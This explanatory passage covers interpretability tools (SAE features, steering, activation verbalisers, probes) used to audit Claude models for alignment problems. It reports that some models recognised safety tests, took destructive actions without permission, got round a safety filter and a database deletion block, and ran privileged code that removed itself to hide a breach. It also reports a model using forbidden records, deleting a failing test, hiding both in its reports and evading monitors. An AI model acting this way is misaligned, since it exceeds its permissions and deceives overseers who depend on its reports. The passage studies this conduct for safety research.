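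Critics also worry that proxy tasks will discourage some valuable research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work on a model's internals carries overhead that competing methods don't, so the research that survives will be what scores well rather than what improves understanding. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. *A Pragmatic Vision* does allow open-ended exploration, as long as researchers set a time limit and finish with an objective test. It notes that work on the Assistant Axis began with a month or two exploring the vague question "What is the Assistant?"

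Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Understanding why a safety method works also makes it easier to predict whether it will work on future models. Gao reports progress in small models built to be interpretable, where about six neurons and attention channels can explain a simple behaviour. But Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised. One respondent to the essay doubts that full understanding is possible, because a model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind.

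*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants to interpret models. In its main example, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. A second network receives only that list and answers questions about the model's behaviour. People can read the list and test many of the answers by experiment.

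## Using all three tools to audit frontier models

A company auditing a new model is in a harder position than the organisers of the hidden-goal experiment, because nobody can tell it whether its answer is right. It can only check whether different tools lead to the same answer. Anthropic's system cards show how this has worked since September 2025, when the company examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Anthropic believes this was the first such audit of a frontier model.

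### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Sonnet 4.5 did very well on tests designed to tempt it into misconduct, but it often said they looked like tests. One set contained 100 scenarios that gave it a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. It took no harmful action in any of them, but it mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time. Models rarely misbehave after saying this, so the good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Discarding the answers that mention a test would solve the problem only if the model always wrote down its suspicions.

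The researchers first trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and checked that the SAE worked about equally well on other snapshots. They then compared each feature's average activation in an early snapshot and in the final model. On four sets of misconduct tests, features for fake or artificial content were among the ten that had increased most. One for "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two sets, third on another and fifth on the last. Feature activations hardly changed on ordinary documents.

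For the 100 scenarios, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase can't have come from the model's own remarks about tests. But the top-ten lists also included features for word fragments and for colons in data files, and people picked out the features that seemed relevant. The scenarios also closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, which may have made them unusually easy to recognise.

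The researchers tested whether this recognition affected behaviour by subtracting 14 vectors, one at a time, from the activations at every token. Ten were decoder directions of SAE features, including four from the comparison of snapshots. The remaining four were contrast vectors, each computed from two short prompts. One was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario".

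| Test | Mentions a test, no steering | Harmful actions, no steering | Harmful actions, strongest effect of steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the 100 scenarios, all 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but most caused harmful actions in no more than 5% of cases. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten randomly chosen SAE features, scaled to the same length as the 14 vectors. These reduced mentions of tests less and caused no harmful actions, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the results.

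The researchers didn't adjust the contrast vectors to the same length, so the control is weaker for them and the experiment can't show which kind of vector works better. Google DeepMind still later cited the experiment as a case where a contrast vector beat SAE features.

Steering may also have changed something other than the model's awareness of being tested. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When the researchers subtracted a contrast between "undergoing testing" and "having a conversation", it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. An unspoken suspicion may have been restraining it, but the researchers acknowledge that steering may instead have impaired its reasoning or put it into a state where it took every available action.

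A vector could also combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour. The researchers thought this unlikely because there is no reference to good or bad conduct in the contrasting prompts. But in June 2026 Anthropic reported that work by Aranguri and Bloom and some of its own experiments suggested that the testing-conversation vector also affects how conversational and friendly the model is. A friendlier model might go along with more requests whether or not it suspects a test.

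The researchers also checked whether the features predicted behaviour without steering. They collected 1,000 answers from an earlier snapshot of the model, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the four features distinguished good behaviour from bad only a little better than chance, and they did even worse when measured on the prompts alone. Steering with these features can change the model's behaviour, but the features explain little of its normal variation.

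In a further experiment, another AI played the users and tools in 50 longer scenarios. One put Sonnet 4.5 in charge of a mine that was polluting villages' drinking water. The unsteered model said this looked like a test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept production going even after learning that people were being poisoned. The strongest effects in this experiment clearly exceeded those of random features. In most of the added misconduct, the model obeyed harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own goals, and misconduct never exceeded the level of two earlier Claude models. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over those models.

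### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners because the model is good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The researchers studied the internals of several early versions, so the final model may behave differently.

The researchers used SAE features to flag possible problems during training. An automated system wrote contrasting examples of deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and other concerns, then identified the matching features. The researchers sampled transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. People then read the most worrying of those that remained.

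A "strategic manipulation" feature flagged an episode in which the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be scored on. Features for snooping and bypassing security flagged another, in which the model was supposed to work in a web browser but found a way to run system commands. A feature for guilt and shame was active when the model emptied some files it should have deleted. This workaround was valid, because a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files. But if the model represented the workaround as wrong, rewarding it might have taught the model to ignore restrictions elsewhere.

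The transcripts confirm what the model did in each episode, so these findings don't depend on the features being labeled correctly. But the findings can't show how much misconduct the alarms missed. The analysis also doesn't compare SAE features with ordinary probes, which usually detect known concepts at least as well.

### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. The researchers cut transcripts of real coding sessions just before such an action and had the model continue from there many times. It was less likely to act destructively when it reasoned before acting.

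They then steered these continuations with persona vectors and with emotion vectors, which are contrast vectors built from stories whose characters feel a particular emotion. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model think less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, and so did persona vectors for perfectionism, caution and analytical thinking. Because positive and negative emotions pushed the behaviour in opposite directions, a general disturbance from steering is unlikely to explain the results.

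Reading the same vectors in unsteered sessions gave a matching pattern. Vectors for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions than before pauses to think in otherwise similar sessions, while vectors for negative emotions and careful personas were less active. This is better evidence that the directions matter in normal use than Sonnet 4.5's weakly predictive features provided. However, steering and reading used the same vectors, so their agreement doesn't show that "peaceful" correctly describes what the vector represents. The vector might instead represent an easy situation in which nothing seems to need a second thought.

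An SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" had a more complicated effect. In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. When the user objected that the model had done this before, the model searched a running program's memory for the credentials. The feature was active during the search and peaked when the model proposed the riskiest steps.

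Steering in *either* direction made the model search less. It seemed not to consider the idea and tried ordinary methods when the feature was suppressed, while amplifying the feature made it more likely to call the task unsafe and refuse. In some other sessions, moderate amplification increased the misconduct and stronger amplification reduced it. The standard steering control of checking that the opposite vector has the opposite effect would have been misleading here. Testing a range of strengths and counting refusals separately revealed these effects.

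The researchers suggest that the feature represents both a risky action and that the action is wrong. As support, they note that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, such as "hateful" and "disgusted". But the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, so each of these vectors accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length.

They had less success tracing how training had changed the model's misconduct. The same feature often had different effects in different snapshots, and its effect had no clear connection with how much its activity had changed. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on changes in activation alone, as the first step of the Sonnet 4.5 audit did. In some cases, simply searching the text of the training data for commands typical of the misconduct was enough to find examples that had rewarded it.

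### What was active during the cover-ups

In two rare episodes, an early version of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid what it had done. The researchers studied these episodes with SAE features and an activation verbaliser, a language model trained to describe a single activation in words. The verbaliser's descriptions can contain made-up details, so the researchers gave more weight to ideas that appeared in its descriptions at several tokens.

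In the first episode, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It inserted code into a configuration file that would run with greater privileges, and designed the code to remove itself afterwards. In a code comment, the model gave an innocent reason for the removal, that it would keep later file comparisons tidy. But features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active, and the verbaliser described the removal as "cleanup to avoid detection".

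In the second, the model had instructions not to read certain database records. While fixing another problem, it ran a search that was too broad, and the answer to its task appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the answer would look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that seeing the answer was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, followed by features for avoiding suspicion.

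The two tools give consistent results for both episodes, but they read the same model's activations, so they could be wrong in the same way. In the second episode, the model's written reasoning also reveals the deception, while in the first, the evidence about intent comes mainly from the internals. The researchers report no steering for either episode, so neither result shows that the active features caused the cover-up.

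A related case shows why a feature's name doesn't establish intent. A safety filter blocked the model from putting a dangerous setting in a script. The model agreed with the filter, then wrote a version that let the user add the setting later. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate. The researchers conclude that the features reflected an attempt to get round a check, but didn't show that the model represented the attempt as wrong.

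### Measuring suspicion the model doesn't mention

The verbaliser also provided the main evidence that Mythos Preview recognised tests without saying so. The researchers applied it to the token just before each of the model's turns in simulated audits, excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing. Its output showed no sign of suspicion in 83.0% of turns, unclear signs in 9.4% and awareness of a test in 7.6%, most of it unspoken. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions within Anthropic, it showed awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. However, real sessions rarely involve events as dramatic as those in the audits, which may partly explain the difference.

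A difference-in-means probe for test awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. The researchers illustrated test awareness with four conversations that both methods had flagged. In one, a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and discussed the dangers of nuclear proliferation as if the request were real, while the verbaliser's output described a safety test.

They then subtracted contrast vectors for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when unobserved. As controls, they used unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Subtracting the relevant vectors made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more, mainly by helping users with harmful requests. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The rate of misconduct was still lower than in two earlier Claude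 models without steering.

In two training episodes, the verbaliser detected reasoning about a grader, the program or model that scores an answer. In one, the model was told to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The verbaliser referred to grading at about 10% of tokens. SAE features for rule-breaking were active, but none for graders were. The researchers trusted the verbaliser because it mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the concept. They didn't test whether thoughts about the grader affected the model's behaviour.

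### Emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the researchers applied emotion vectors and SAE features together to destructive actions, but not to two other important kinds of misconduct, the cover-ups and reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task). After repeated failures, a "desperation" vector became increasingly active, and its activity dropped when the model found a way to cheat. The table shows which methods the Mythos Preview card reports for each kind of behaviour.

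| Behaviour | Emotion vectors | SAE features | Verbaliser | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cover-ups | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward hacking after failures | Yes | No | No | No |

This leaves two hypotheses open. The model may have functional emotions, internal states that affect its behaviour much as emotions affect people's, or it may represent situations, such as having few options left or being watched while hiding something. Under the second hypothesis, emotion vectors would work because people describe such situations in emotional language, but the vectors would miss any part of a situation that has no emotional counterpart. A monitor built from them could overlook a calm, calculated cover-up, and steering a model towards calm might change its tone without making it safer.

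Peiris favours the second hypothesis, partly because paranoia and perfectionism had the same effect on destructive actions although only one is an emotion. Both could put the model in a situation that calls for care. The emotions also seem to differ in how they relate to bad behaviour, since frustration made destructive actions less likely while desperation preceded cheating. In another episode, the model could not complete a proof. Desperation fell when the model settled on a trivial approach, and vectors for hope and satisfaction rose as it presented an incorrect proof.

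These observations fit the emotional account better than Peiris allows. People are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong, and frustration and desperation need not lead to the same behaviour. Peiris anticipates the second point and objects that it makes the emotional account hard to refute. But the situational hypothesis is also hard to refute, because almost any pattern of activity can be described as a response to some situation.

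The main proposed test measures emotion vectors during the cover-ups. If they stay flat while features for concealment are strongly active, emotion vectors cannot detect something important. The permissions episode is especially suitable because the verbaliser described growing excitement while the model built the exploit and purely strategic thinking while it hid the evidence. Peiris also suggests measuring the cosine similarity between concealment features and emotion vectors, and checking whether SAE features for reward hacking become active before the desperation vector does.

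If emotion vectors stayed flat during misconduct, that would be a useful warning for anyone using them to monitor a model. It wouldn't rule out functional emotions, which needn't be involved in every kind of misconduct. Active vectors wouldn't settle the question either, because emotions and situations would also go together under the situational hypothesis. Timing is weak evidence too, since a feature can become active first without causing what follows. Peiris acknowledges that finding out how the model organises these concepts would require interventions.

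### How later audits changed

The analyses of internals in the later cards for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 don't report Peiris's test and rely much less on SAEs. For Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and awareness of being tested. It ran them on every transcript during most of the later stage of training, whereas it had only sampled transcripts for Mythos Preview. An AI investigator then examined the most worrying transcripts, mainly using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that includes a newer verbaliser.

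One case comes close to the proposed test. A probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model found and used the reference solution to a coding task, then left this out of its final report. The verbaliser described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice. An emotion probe was therefore active during a kind of concealment. But the researchers found the transcript because the probe was active, so the case doesn't show how often emotion probes miss concealment. They also report no SAE features for the transcript.

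The study of grader awareness combined the tools more fully. The researchers applied the verbaliser to 50 random tokens from each of many coding transcripts, which came from a model somewhat different from the final one. Signs that the model was thinking about a grader were more common in training tasks where the grader was easier to exploit. Probes built from contrasting prompts gave higher scores to the same transcripts. The researchers again couldn't find the concept with SAEs, either because the SAEs lacked a suitable feature or because the researchers didn't recognise it.

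They then steered against grader awareness. The model became less likely to draw attention to its own good conduct, declare that it had followed instructions or present minor decisions as judgment calls. Its training reward also fell, as expected if these habits please graders. Steering mostly changed presentation, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misconduct. They had found the concept with the verbaliser, supported it with probes and used steering to show that it could affect behaviour.

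The tools' results were less consistent on whether Mythos 5 recognised safety tests. The researchers compared the verbaliser, contrast probes and the model's own estimate when asked afterwards. All three gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but they were only weakly correlated. On tests adapted from real coding sessions, the probes gave scores similar to those for real use, while the other two measures gave much higher scores. A developer relying only on the probes would have concluded that these tests were realistic. Either the measures capture different kinds of awareness, or some of them are unreliable.

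Steering was also less conclusive than before. Only the vector for behaving differently when unobserved clearly reduced mentions of tests and increased misconduct. Some control vectors raised misconduct by a comparable amount, so the increase may not have come specifically from suppressing awareness of tests. The researchers steered at a tenth of the relative strength used on Mythos Preview, which makes the two models hard to compare.

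Anthropic's July 2026 analysis of Claude Opus 5's internals used only the natural language autoencoder. In one episode, a policy had blocked the model from deleting rows in a database. Just before the model used a workaround, the autoencoder's verbaliser described approval from the user, although the user had given none. This could explain why the model went ahead, but the description may have had no basis in the model's activations. A probe trained on real and imagined permission could have provided a second reading, and steering could have tested whether a belief that the user had approved affected what the model did.

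Such checks may matter more as models get better at controlling their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks without detection. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.
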